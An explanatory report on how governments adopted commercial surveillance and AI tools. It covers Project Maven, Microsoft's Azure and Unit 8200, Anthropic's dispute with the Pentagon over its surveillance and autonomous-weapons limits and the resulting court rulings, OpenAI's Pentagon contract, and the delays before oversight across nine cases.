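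### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The project's software was meant to pick out vehicles, people and other objects so that analysts could focus on the relevant footage. Google supplied some of the AI through a reseller, and few of its employees knew about the work until early 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google replied that the software was for non-offensive uses, though an analyst who uses it to find a vehicle can pass the location to someone planning a strike.

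In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which ended the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The Pentagon continued the project without Google, and Palantir took over much of the work. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's employees got their company out of the project, but there is little sign that they delayed the project for long.

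In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted less than seven years and which nobody outside the company could have enforced. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with like-minded governments to support national security. By December, Gemini was available on GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's AI platform.

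### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system had been running since 2022 and covered ordinary people in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's slogan for the project was "a million calls an hour". Because the unit kept everything, officers could go back through the calls of someone who had only just attracted their interest. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for detaining people in the West Bank. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

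Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military after employees protested and journalists reported on it. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The company had therefore disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Its other work for the military, including cybersecurity, continued.

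Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but the company had no good way to detect it. A cloud supplier knows how much storage a customer rents, where the data is, and which services the customer uses and pays for, but it generally promises not to look at the contents. According to leaked files, Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. Microsoft could not have determined from the amount alone whether the data was phone calls or satellite images. Even the second review used only Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose reporters had sources that Microsoft could not consult.

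Microsoft also acted too late to deprive the unit of the recordings. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the military confirmed this. Microsoft still showed that a large supplier could withdraw services from an intelligence agency in wartime, and the unit presumably had to spend time and money replacing them.

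A government can try to rule out this kind of withdrawal in advance. In October 2025 the same news organisations reported that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon barred the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use broke their usual terms. In the United States, the Pentagon was asking Anthropic for similar freedom.

### Anthropic's two limits

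In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the Pentagon wanted it to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but insisted on prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

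Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. In a public statement in February 2026, he pointed out that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

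Purchased data seems to have been one of the last points in dispute. The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei told staff that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing "bulk acquired data". The memo gives only Anthropic's account of the negotiations.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed officials on 9 January 2026 to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. Relations with Anthropic had also suffered because one of its executives had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object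 to this use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and exclude it from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods, to obtain Claude without restrictions. The two threats seem contradictory, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the government to buy and the second that the government needs it.

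Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that wider boycott.

### The two designations

Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers of information technology. He was the first to use such a designation against an American company, according to Quartz (2026).

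| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 defence legislation | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
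| Purpose | To spy on, deny, disrupt or degrade the system | To spy on, deny, disrupt or manipulate the product or its data |
| Court that hears challenges | In this case, a federal district court in California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |

Both laws require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also requires him to notify the supplier and let it respond before he acts, but he can postpone this in urgent cases.

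The reasons for the designations came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations and was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

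### The California rulings

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider ban on 26 March. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her objection to the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could be labelled a potential adversary in this way.

On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. MeriTalk explained that defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other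 federal agencies could keep using it.

Lin's final ruling in August rejected the section 3252 designation for several reasons. She read the law as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company that openly insists on a contract term. The Pentagon had broken its own rules by having Michael assess the risk instead of the under secretary for intelligence. It had also given Congress no discussion of less intrusive measures, such as not renewing the contract.

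Her account of how the Pentagon runs Claude undermined Michael's main fear. Anthropic trains a version and hands it over, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it before deciding whether to use it. Once they have installed it, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Updating it means replacing it with a newly trained version. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and was arguing instead that the company might secretly build its own judgements into a future version.

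Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a hearing before acting. She pointed to the attacks on Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" and to Michael's complaint about the press. She noted that officials were discussing the use of Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude in the ordinary way. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

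### The appeals court ruling

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under this law without any bad motive, because the legal test is what the supplier did to the product. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin described one case in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

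Katsas also thought that testing each version gave too little protection. He reasoned that the Pentagon needs new models and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", so the supplier can build in restrictions whenever it trains a new model. On less intrusive measures, he accepted that Hegseth could choose a clean break over examining every contractor's use of Claude.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" in the statute, so it should cover similarly subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would know they could receive the same designation for refusing the secretary's terms.

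#### Why the courts disagreed

The disagreement is partly due to the different wording of the two laws. Section 3252 uses "an adversary", which suggests an enemy, while section 4713 uses "any person", which clearly covers an American supplier. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, but held that a different definition applied under section 4713.

But the statutes do not explain why the courts reached opposite conclusions about free speech. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas relies on the order of events. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract despite the company's years of campaigning for AI safety. Negotiations continued after Amodei published an essay on the dangers of military AI in January. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the contract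 term. Lin relies on the same events but notes that the term had been in dispute for months before officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk. By then the dispute was public, and officials announced the punishment the day after Amodei's statement.

Both readings of the timing are plausible, because Anthropic's public statement of 26 February was also its refusal. Michael's memo seems to support Lin's reading, since he named the company's behaviour in the press as one reason the risk had risen. But the memo does not show that he would have recommended anything different if Anthropic had refused in private.

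The majority's definition of manipulation is harder to defend. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under it all of them would seem to pose the same legal risk, and the secretary would choose which to exclude. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's discussions pointed to a different kind of threat.

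On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, and the section 4713 designation remained in force.

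### What OpenAI agreed

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use them for all lawful purposes. In the extract OpenAI first published, the Pentagon promised to follow existing surveillance law and not to use the models for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

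This did little about purchased data, because agencies maintain that existing law allows them to buy it. After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI announced additional wording on 2 March. The Pentagon agreed not to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with "commercially acquired" personal information. Its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, could not use the service without a further change to the contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

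The revised wording addresses the practice that most worried Anthropic, and is more explicit about it than any federal statute. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, still saw important gaps.

| Term | What it appears to forbid | What it may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No "intentional" domestic surveillance | Setting out to monitor Americans | Gathering their data while looking for foreigners |
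| No "deliberate" tracking with purchased data | Following a chosen American through bought location records | Searching everyone's records for a suspicious pattern |
| Limits "consistent with applicable laws" | Illegal surveillance | Practices that government lawyers consider legal |
| No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies | Use by the NSA under the current contract | Use after a change to the contract |

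Suppose a military analyst buys the location records of 40,000 phones that have been near an army base and asks a model which owners might be foreign spies. Nearly all the owners are Americans. The analyst could say that the search is for foreigners and does not deliberately track Americans, but the model would still have examined the movements of tens of thousands of Americans. A judge might reject this defence, but the people in the data would probably never learn of the search, and they are not parties to the contract.

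OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot check whether other clauses close these gaps. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, observed that the terms first published did not give OpenAI what Anthropic had wanted, a free-standing right to prohibit lawful uses. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the technical safeguards as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just won the work.

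OpenAI argued that its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's because they did not depend only on contract wording. It would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has more ongoing control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude on the Pentagon's systems. This is hard to reconcile with the government's argument that Anthropic's power over its model made it a security risk. The government could answer that OpenAI had agreed to all lawful uses and so had less reason to interfere.

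### Whether suppliers should set limits

Part of the government's case is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the chief executive of an AI company. Courts can interpret a statute, but the supplier largely decides what "mass surveillance" means in its usage policy. Twitter and Dataminr, for example, decided between themselves what counted as surveillance of protests. A supplier could also abuse this power, for instance by refusing to help with a lawful investigation of its business partners.

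Another, more practical objection is that a military system may combine products from many companies, and its users cannot follow a different policy for each one during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If that is accurate, a commander might have to wait for an answer during an attack. The Pentagon also cannot easily inspect a model for unwanted restrictions, because inspectors cannot tell from the numbers inside it how it will behave, and tests cover only some situations. A commentator in Lawfare who considered the designation unlawful still accepted that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

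These arguments give the government good reasons to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but much weaker reasons to threaten the company's other business. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and a smaller company might have accepted any terms to avoid such a loss.

Anthropic argues that "all lawful uses" means something different once AI can do the analysis. Agencies no longer need many analysts to make sense of the records they buy, but the law on buying data has barely changed. The United States has no equivalent of the German ruling on automated police analysis, so for now a supplier's refusal may be one of the few restrictions on using AI to analyze purchased records.

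Anthropic can also reply that refusing a customer does not veto its decisions. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and one signed within hours. This reply would be less convincing if every frontier developer insisted on the same limits, because the government would then have no comparable model to buy. But a limit that only one company applies mostly changes who gets the contract, as Google's withdrawal from Maven did. Suppliers therefore have the most influence when they all apply the same limits, which is also when the government's objection to unelected power is strongest.

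Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, the limit on surveillance would have been difficult to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limit was purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The features that protected Claude from interference by Anthropic also made it hard for the company to notice abuse. Anthropic would have depended on whistle-blowers or journalists to discover a breach, as Microsoft did.

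Anthropic's limit also covered only Americans. Microsoft banned mass surveillance of civilians anywhere, so it could act on behalf of Palestinians. Under Anthropic's terms, a US agency could have used Claude to analyse foreigners' phone calls on a similar scale, if this was lawful.

Congress could settle much of the dispute over surveillance by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. "All lawful uses" would then exclude many of the searches that Anthropic wanted to prevent. The rule would come from elected officials, as the government says it should, and would bind the customers of every supplier, including agencies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

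## What the cases share and where they differ

Congress restricted the airline screening system CAPPS II before it had screened any passengers. In most of the other cases, agencies used a commercial tool for years before any court, legislature or regulator limited its use, and some uses still have no specific limit.

| Case | Original use | Route to the state | First known state use | First public exposure | First binding limit | What triggered it | What remained |
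|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORA | Catching casino cheats | In-Q-Tel investment | Unclear; perhaps the FBI, December 2003 | By July 2002 | 2015, on bulk demands for records, not on the software | Snowden's disclosures | Successor products; voluntary handovers |
| Passenger scoring (CAPPS II) | Stopping card fraud | Prototype contracts | Tests only, from 2002 | September 2001, as a proposal | Autumn 2003, on spending | Objections over privacy and accuracy | Passenger scoring by the border agency |
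| Palantir in Hesse | Stopping payment fraud | Police contract | 2017 | By 2018 | February 2023 | A constitutional complaint | The software, under an amended law |
| Clearview AI | Identifying people for businesses | Free trials | 2019 | Early 2020 | 2021 in Sweden, 2022 in Illinois | A regulator and a lawsuit | The database and federal customers |
| Geofeedia | Marketing and news | Subscription | 2014 or 2015 | 2016 | None from a public body; platforms cut off its data in 2016 | Public records requests | Rival suppliers |
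| Phone location data | Advertising | Data subscription | By December 2018 | 2020 | 2024, on brokers only | Action by the Federal Trade Commission | Federal purchases |
| Flock cameras | Deterring burglars | Police contracts and sharing by customers | Unclear; after 2017 | Open from the start; immigration searches in May 2025 | Older than Flock in California; July 2025 in Virginia | Varied by state | Thousands of police customers |
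| Chinese face matching | Verifying payments, sorting photos | Police tenders | Mid-2010s | April 2019, for ethnic profiling | None that restricts police much | – | Police use and exports |
| Language models | Office work and consumer chat | Cloud suppliers, prototype agreements, near-free offers | April 2024, in police reports | 2024, in suppliers' announcements | 2025 in Utah, on police reports only | Concern about undisclosed AI text | Nearly all other uses |

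### How long limits took

HNC was leading work on a prototype for CAPPS II by February 2002. About 20 months later, Congress passed a spending law, reproduced by the ACLU, that barred deployment "on other than a test basis" until GAO had reported on matters such as error rates and passengers' right to appeal. Official records disagree about whether the programme ended in August 2004 or in August 2005, the date GAO gives. The earlier date must be right, because *Homeland Security* (Elias, Krouse and Rappaport, 2005) was already describing the programme's replacement in March 2005.

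Utah regulated AI-assisted police reports about a year after Axon launched Draft One, and California's stricter rules took effect after about 20 months. For Clearview, the delay was about two years in Sweden and three in Illinois. Hesse's police had Palantir's software for five or six years before the constitutional ruling. Federal agencies had been buying phone location data for about five years when the Federal Trade Commission first restricted a broker. If the FBI did use NORA in Las Vegas, more than 11 years passed before Congress banned bulk collection through national security letters.

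Some delays have not ended. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used Palantir's software since at least January 2013, and no American court has limited its use as the German court limited Hesse's. The delay can't be calculated for Flock, because California restricted the sharing of license plate data before the company existed.

These figures are minimums, because agencies may have started before the first known use. In-Q-Tel (2002) said it had been working with NORA's developer for more than a year, but did not name any agency that had tried the software.

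### Why oversight came late

#### Purchases without a vote or a warrant

Phone location data fits this explanation best. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* describes what an agency needs to buy Americans' data: "No warrant, no court order, just a procurement contract." Clearview's free trials and Amazon's $7-a-month face searches cost too little to require a vote.

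Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, argues that federal grants have a similar effect on local government. Two Homeland Security programmes alone awarded more than $18 billion between 2003 and 2014. In the cities Crump studied, federal funders did not require police to involve elected representatives or to write rules for using the equipment.

In 2007, the Justice Department gave a regional police data agency in San Diego $418,000 to develop face matching for officers on patrol. Officers apparently began using it in 2011, and the public learned of it from journalists and campaigners in November 2013. Elected officials on the agency's board had been only vaguely aware of the project. In February 2015 the board adopted rules that mostly limited searches to detained people without reliable identification, and required officers to delete the photographs within 24 hours.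 Public exposure led to these rules but did not shrink the programme, which by then had about 800 registered users.

Federal grants also paid for MATRIX, but they were not the main route in any of the nine cases in the table. Crump's argument therefore explains local policing better than it explains intelligence or immigration agencies. Her cases also show that a council vote may achieve little if members do not understand what they are approving. Seattle's council approved a police drone without realising it, and Oakland's spent two minutes reviewing plans for its surveillance centre.

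#### Secrecy

Joh (2017) argues in *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* that suppliers help to keep police technology hidden from courts and the public. Her clearest example is the stingray, a device that imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones identify themselves to it. To get one, Baltimore's police agreed that, if the FBI asked, they would seek to have a case dismissed rather than reveal information about the device. Judges could not decide whether such searches needed a warrant if they were never told about them. In 2016 a Maryland appeals court held that police had needed a warrant to find a suspect this way, and criticised them for concealing the device.

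The contracts for Locate X, the phone-tracking product, had a similar effect. The journalist Byron Tau writes in a book reviewed by the think tank AEI that the contracts barred customers from ever mentioning the product's data in court records.

Joh also argues that a dominant supplier can make policy through product design. In 2017 Taser, which sold stun guns to most American police forces, renamed itself Axon and offered every department free body cameras for a year. Axon later designed Draft One to discard its first drafts, and so decided what evidence would survive in every department that used it. *The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies* describes companies as racing to develop the dominant platform for police data. Departments may find such a platform hard to leave. When New York's police cancelled their Palantir contract in 2017, the company gave them its analysis without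 the key needed to translate it for their new system, saying that sharing the key would compromise its intellectual property.

Joh's argument is weaker where the agency is the more powerful party. The FBI oversaw many of the stingray agreements, so the government wanted secrecy too. ICE controls who can use its ELITE app, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for trying to set limits.

Secrecy does not seem to be the main cause of late oversight, because in two of these cases most of the delay came after exposure. Journalists exposed federal purchases of phone location data a little over a year after the first known use, but the first order against a broker took about four more years. Hesse's use of Palantir was public for most of the time before the court ruled. In San Diego, most of the delay probably came before exposure, since the public found out after about two years and new rules followed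 15 months later.

#### Laws written for collection

Palantir's software is the best example of the gap the German court recognised between laws on collecting data and laws on analysing it, and language models widen that gap.

The gap in regulation begins at collection when agencies buy data, because the rules on demanding records often don't cover buying them. Friedman and Citron (2024) write in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance* that police acquire personal data in bulk, without suspecting the people concerned, "largely in a regulatory vacuum".

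In several cases, however, a suitable law already existed. Homeland Security agencies broke the E-Government Act when they bought location data without approved privacy assessments. Some Californian police forces shared plate data with other states although the attorney general considered this illegal. Clearview has apparently not paid most of its European fines. Someone with the power to enforce these laws had to find the breach and act on it.

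#### Emergencies

The attacks of September 2001 sped up adoption. According to Elias and colleagues, the "No Fly" list had fewer than 20 names on the day of the attacks and reportedly more than 20,000 three years later. In Las Vegas, the FBI collected records on about 250,000 visitors because of a mistaken warning.

Congress restricted CAPPS II and closed Total Information Awareness, the Pentagon's data-mining project, two years after the September 11 attacks, when fear of terrorism was still strong. Flock, Geofeedia and Clearview spread without a comparable emergency. An emergency therefore explains why adoption is fast better than it explains why oversight is late. The longer effect of the 2001 emergency may be financial, because the grants that Congress expanded afterward continued for more than a decade and paid for equipment that police also used for ordinary crime.

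### How far function creep explains the cases

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. Writers often use the term more broadly, for any gradual expansion of a system's uses. Koops asks why gradual expansion should be a concern at all, since many useful technologies acquire new functions. Each new use looks like a small step, but the system eventually does something different in kind, without people having had the chance to debate the change.

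Tucson's use of Webloc fits this definition well. Police bought the phone-tracking tool for sex trafficking investigations and later used it for cigarette thefts and protests. The expansion of CAPPS II fits less well. That change was contestable but easy to see, because TSA announced that it wanted to look for people with outstanding warrants as well as terrorists.

In most of the nine cases, the largest change also came at the start, when an agency first obtained a tool for advertisers or lenders. Agencies usually bought or tested these tools deliberately, so "function creep" mainly describes what happened afterwards.

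An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally work, because being able to add functions is one of their core features. Language models support this argument, since they have no single proper use to depart from. It is less convincing for number-plate cameras, which have a fairly narrow function that a law can describe.

### Technology that moves in both directions

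NORA is the clearest example of a technology that moved from business to the state. According to the Las Vegas Sun, Jeff Jonas founded the company behind it in 1984 and moved it to Las Vegas in 1993, when it won casino contracts. The company was about 17 years old when In-Q-Tel invested.

In four of the nine cases, state agencies helped develop the technology before or while businesses used it. The Pentagon paid for some of the research behind card-fraud scoring. American defence and intelligence agencies funded early work on face matching, decades before Clearview. CIA analysts shaped Palantir's product before any company bought it. Chinese police supplied data that probably helped face-matching companies develop software for shops.

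Finished products therefore usually do pass from business to the state, but the state often had a part in developing them. This matters for the argument that buying saves public money, because taxpayers may already have paid for some of the research. Governments can also set conditions earlier, when they fund the research or hand over the data.

### Why some limits held

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned in advance. Policing and law accounted for 32 of them. The researchers recorded every factor that influenced each decision, so the same system can be counted under more than one factor.

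Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 decisions. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. A company's decision to withdraw its product contributed to only three. Poor performance is much less prominent in the nine cases here, although GAO's findings about CAPPS II contributed to its cancellation.

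Congress stopped CAPPS II by controlling the funds TSA needed to deploy it. Congress also extended the funding condition to any successor, and later barred Secure Flight from using data brokers' records, according to the ACLU. GAO had found that a contractor working on the programme collected more than 100 million commercial records without informing the public.

But the condition applied only to TSA's programme. The Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that Customs and Border Protection had been assigning risk assessments to passengers for several years through its own Automated Targeting System.

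The end of Total Information Awareness was similarly incomplete. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* reported that some of its programmes could continue in other offices. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) described a comparable intelligence programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, that continued with little publicity and no controversial leader to attract opposition. Chance also played a part in the closure. Senator Ron Wyden said he had pressed harder after discovering that the project included a website for betting on terrorist attacks (Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003)).

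Local councils can find it harder to enforce a spending decision. In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of the city's Flock contract, but the mayor's office kept the cameras running during a review, according to the researcher Beryl Lipton.

A court that can rule on statutes can set a more lasting limit. The German ruling covers everything that the laws of Hesse and Hamburg allowed, so it would also apply to a new version of the software. But the court could act only because people with the right to bring a case did so. American plaintiffs often fail to establish that right, as a privacy group did in 2017 when it sued over a missing privacy assessment.

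Public exposure preceded most of the limits, but it was rarely enough by itself. Reporters have described ICE's ELITE app in detail, and officers still use it. Exposure had the fastest effect when an outsider controlled something the agency or its supplier needed. Geofeedia lost its data feeds within weeks because the platforms could cut it off, and Flock lost contracts because city councils could refuse to renew them.

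### The cases that are missing

The nine cases are not a representative sample, because they include only tools that journalists, campaigners, auditors or the agencies themselves made public. If an agency has kept a tool secret, nobody outside can have limited it, so the true average delay is probably longer than the table suggests. Biometric Update's *Questions about AI police surveillance stretch down the supply chain* notes that the attention Clearview received is unusual and that most suppliers get little public notice.

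Research on the subject also relies heavily on the same few collections of evidence. Au (2021) warns in *Surveillance as a Service* that these collections often share sources and favour English-language material about Europe and the United States. Two reports of the same purchase may therefore rest on a single document. The Chinese case partly offsets the geographical bias, but most of the other cases are American.

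Tools that agencies tried and abandoned are missing for a different reason, because people soon forget them. Predictive policing software, which estimates where crimes will happen or who will commit them, once attracted great interest. One product, PredPol, used records of past crimes to mark 500-foot squares on a map for officers to patrol. Its developer kept the algorithm secret.

Joh explains that predictions based on past arrests may mainly show where police have already been. If two districts have the same number of drug offences but police spend 70 per cent of their time in one, they will probably make about 70 per cent of their arrests there. The software will then recommend that district for more patrols, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the prediction.

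Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, two years after dropping another prediction programme called LASER. The German state of Baden-Württemberg gave up PRECOBS, which predicted burglaries, in 2019. Police in Durham, England, stopped using HART, which estimated suspects' risk of reoffending, in 2020.

Leaving out such failures makes police technology look more permanent and effective than it is, and leaves the next police force less able to learn from them. Few governments keep a public register of the automated systems they use, so Redden and colleagues had to find cancelled systems by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents.

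## Rules for frontier AI, tested against the cases

The European Union has a general AI law that excludes national security. US agencies work mainly under presidential instructions, and Britain relies on a surveillance law that predates modern language models.

### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so a language model that an intelligence service uses only for national security is outside the Act, but the same model is covered when a police force uses it to investigate burglaries.

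Several bans in the EU AI Act have applied to police since February 2025. Nobody may build a face database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, as Clearview did. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. They may scan faces live in public only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start scanning and apply for approval within 24 hours. London's scanning vans, which operate without a judge's approval, would not meet these conditions.

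The Act also sets duties, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems, which include many police tools. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm gives a date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date was for systems already on the market when the rules began, so police may have until 2030 to make existing software comply.

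#### The United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued one memorandum on how federal agencies use AI and another on how they buy it. The first, the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. An agency that cannot reduce the risks enough must stop using the system. Agencies can waive safeguards but must publish the waiver with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

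Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes that both memoranda exclude national security systems, as their predecessors under President Biden did. This category includes most intelligence and classified systems. The memoranda therefore cover the ELITE app that immigration officers use, but not a CIA tool for analysing intelligence. Yet even ELITE did not get the extra safeguards for high-impact systems, because Homeland Security itself decided the app was not high-impact.

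The purchasing memorandum also does not cover AI embedded in common commercial products that have substantial functions besides AI. The chatbot a vendor added to the government's building-maintenance software would probably be exempt.

A separate memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, covered AI in national security. The framework issued with it banned uses such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced it, forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". That ban adds little when people disagree about what the law allows, as they do with purchased location data. The memorandum states that it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. It ordered a new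 policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, and a classified annex.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights. Nguyen and Horowitz, both former officials, are more favourable. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, they welcome its emphasis on holding commanders and agency heads accountable. Horowitz sees more continuity with the Biden policy than change, but questions whether people will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum does not settle who decides which surveillance is lawful, and that Congress should.

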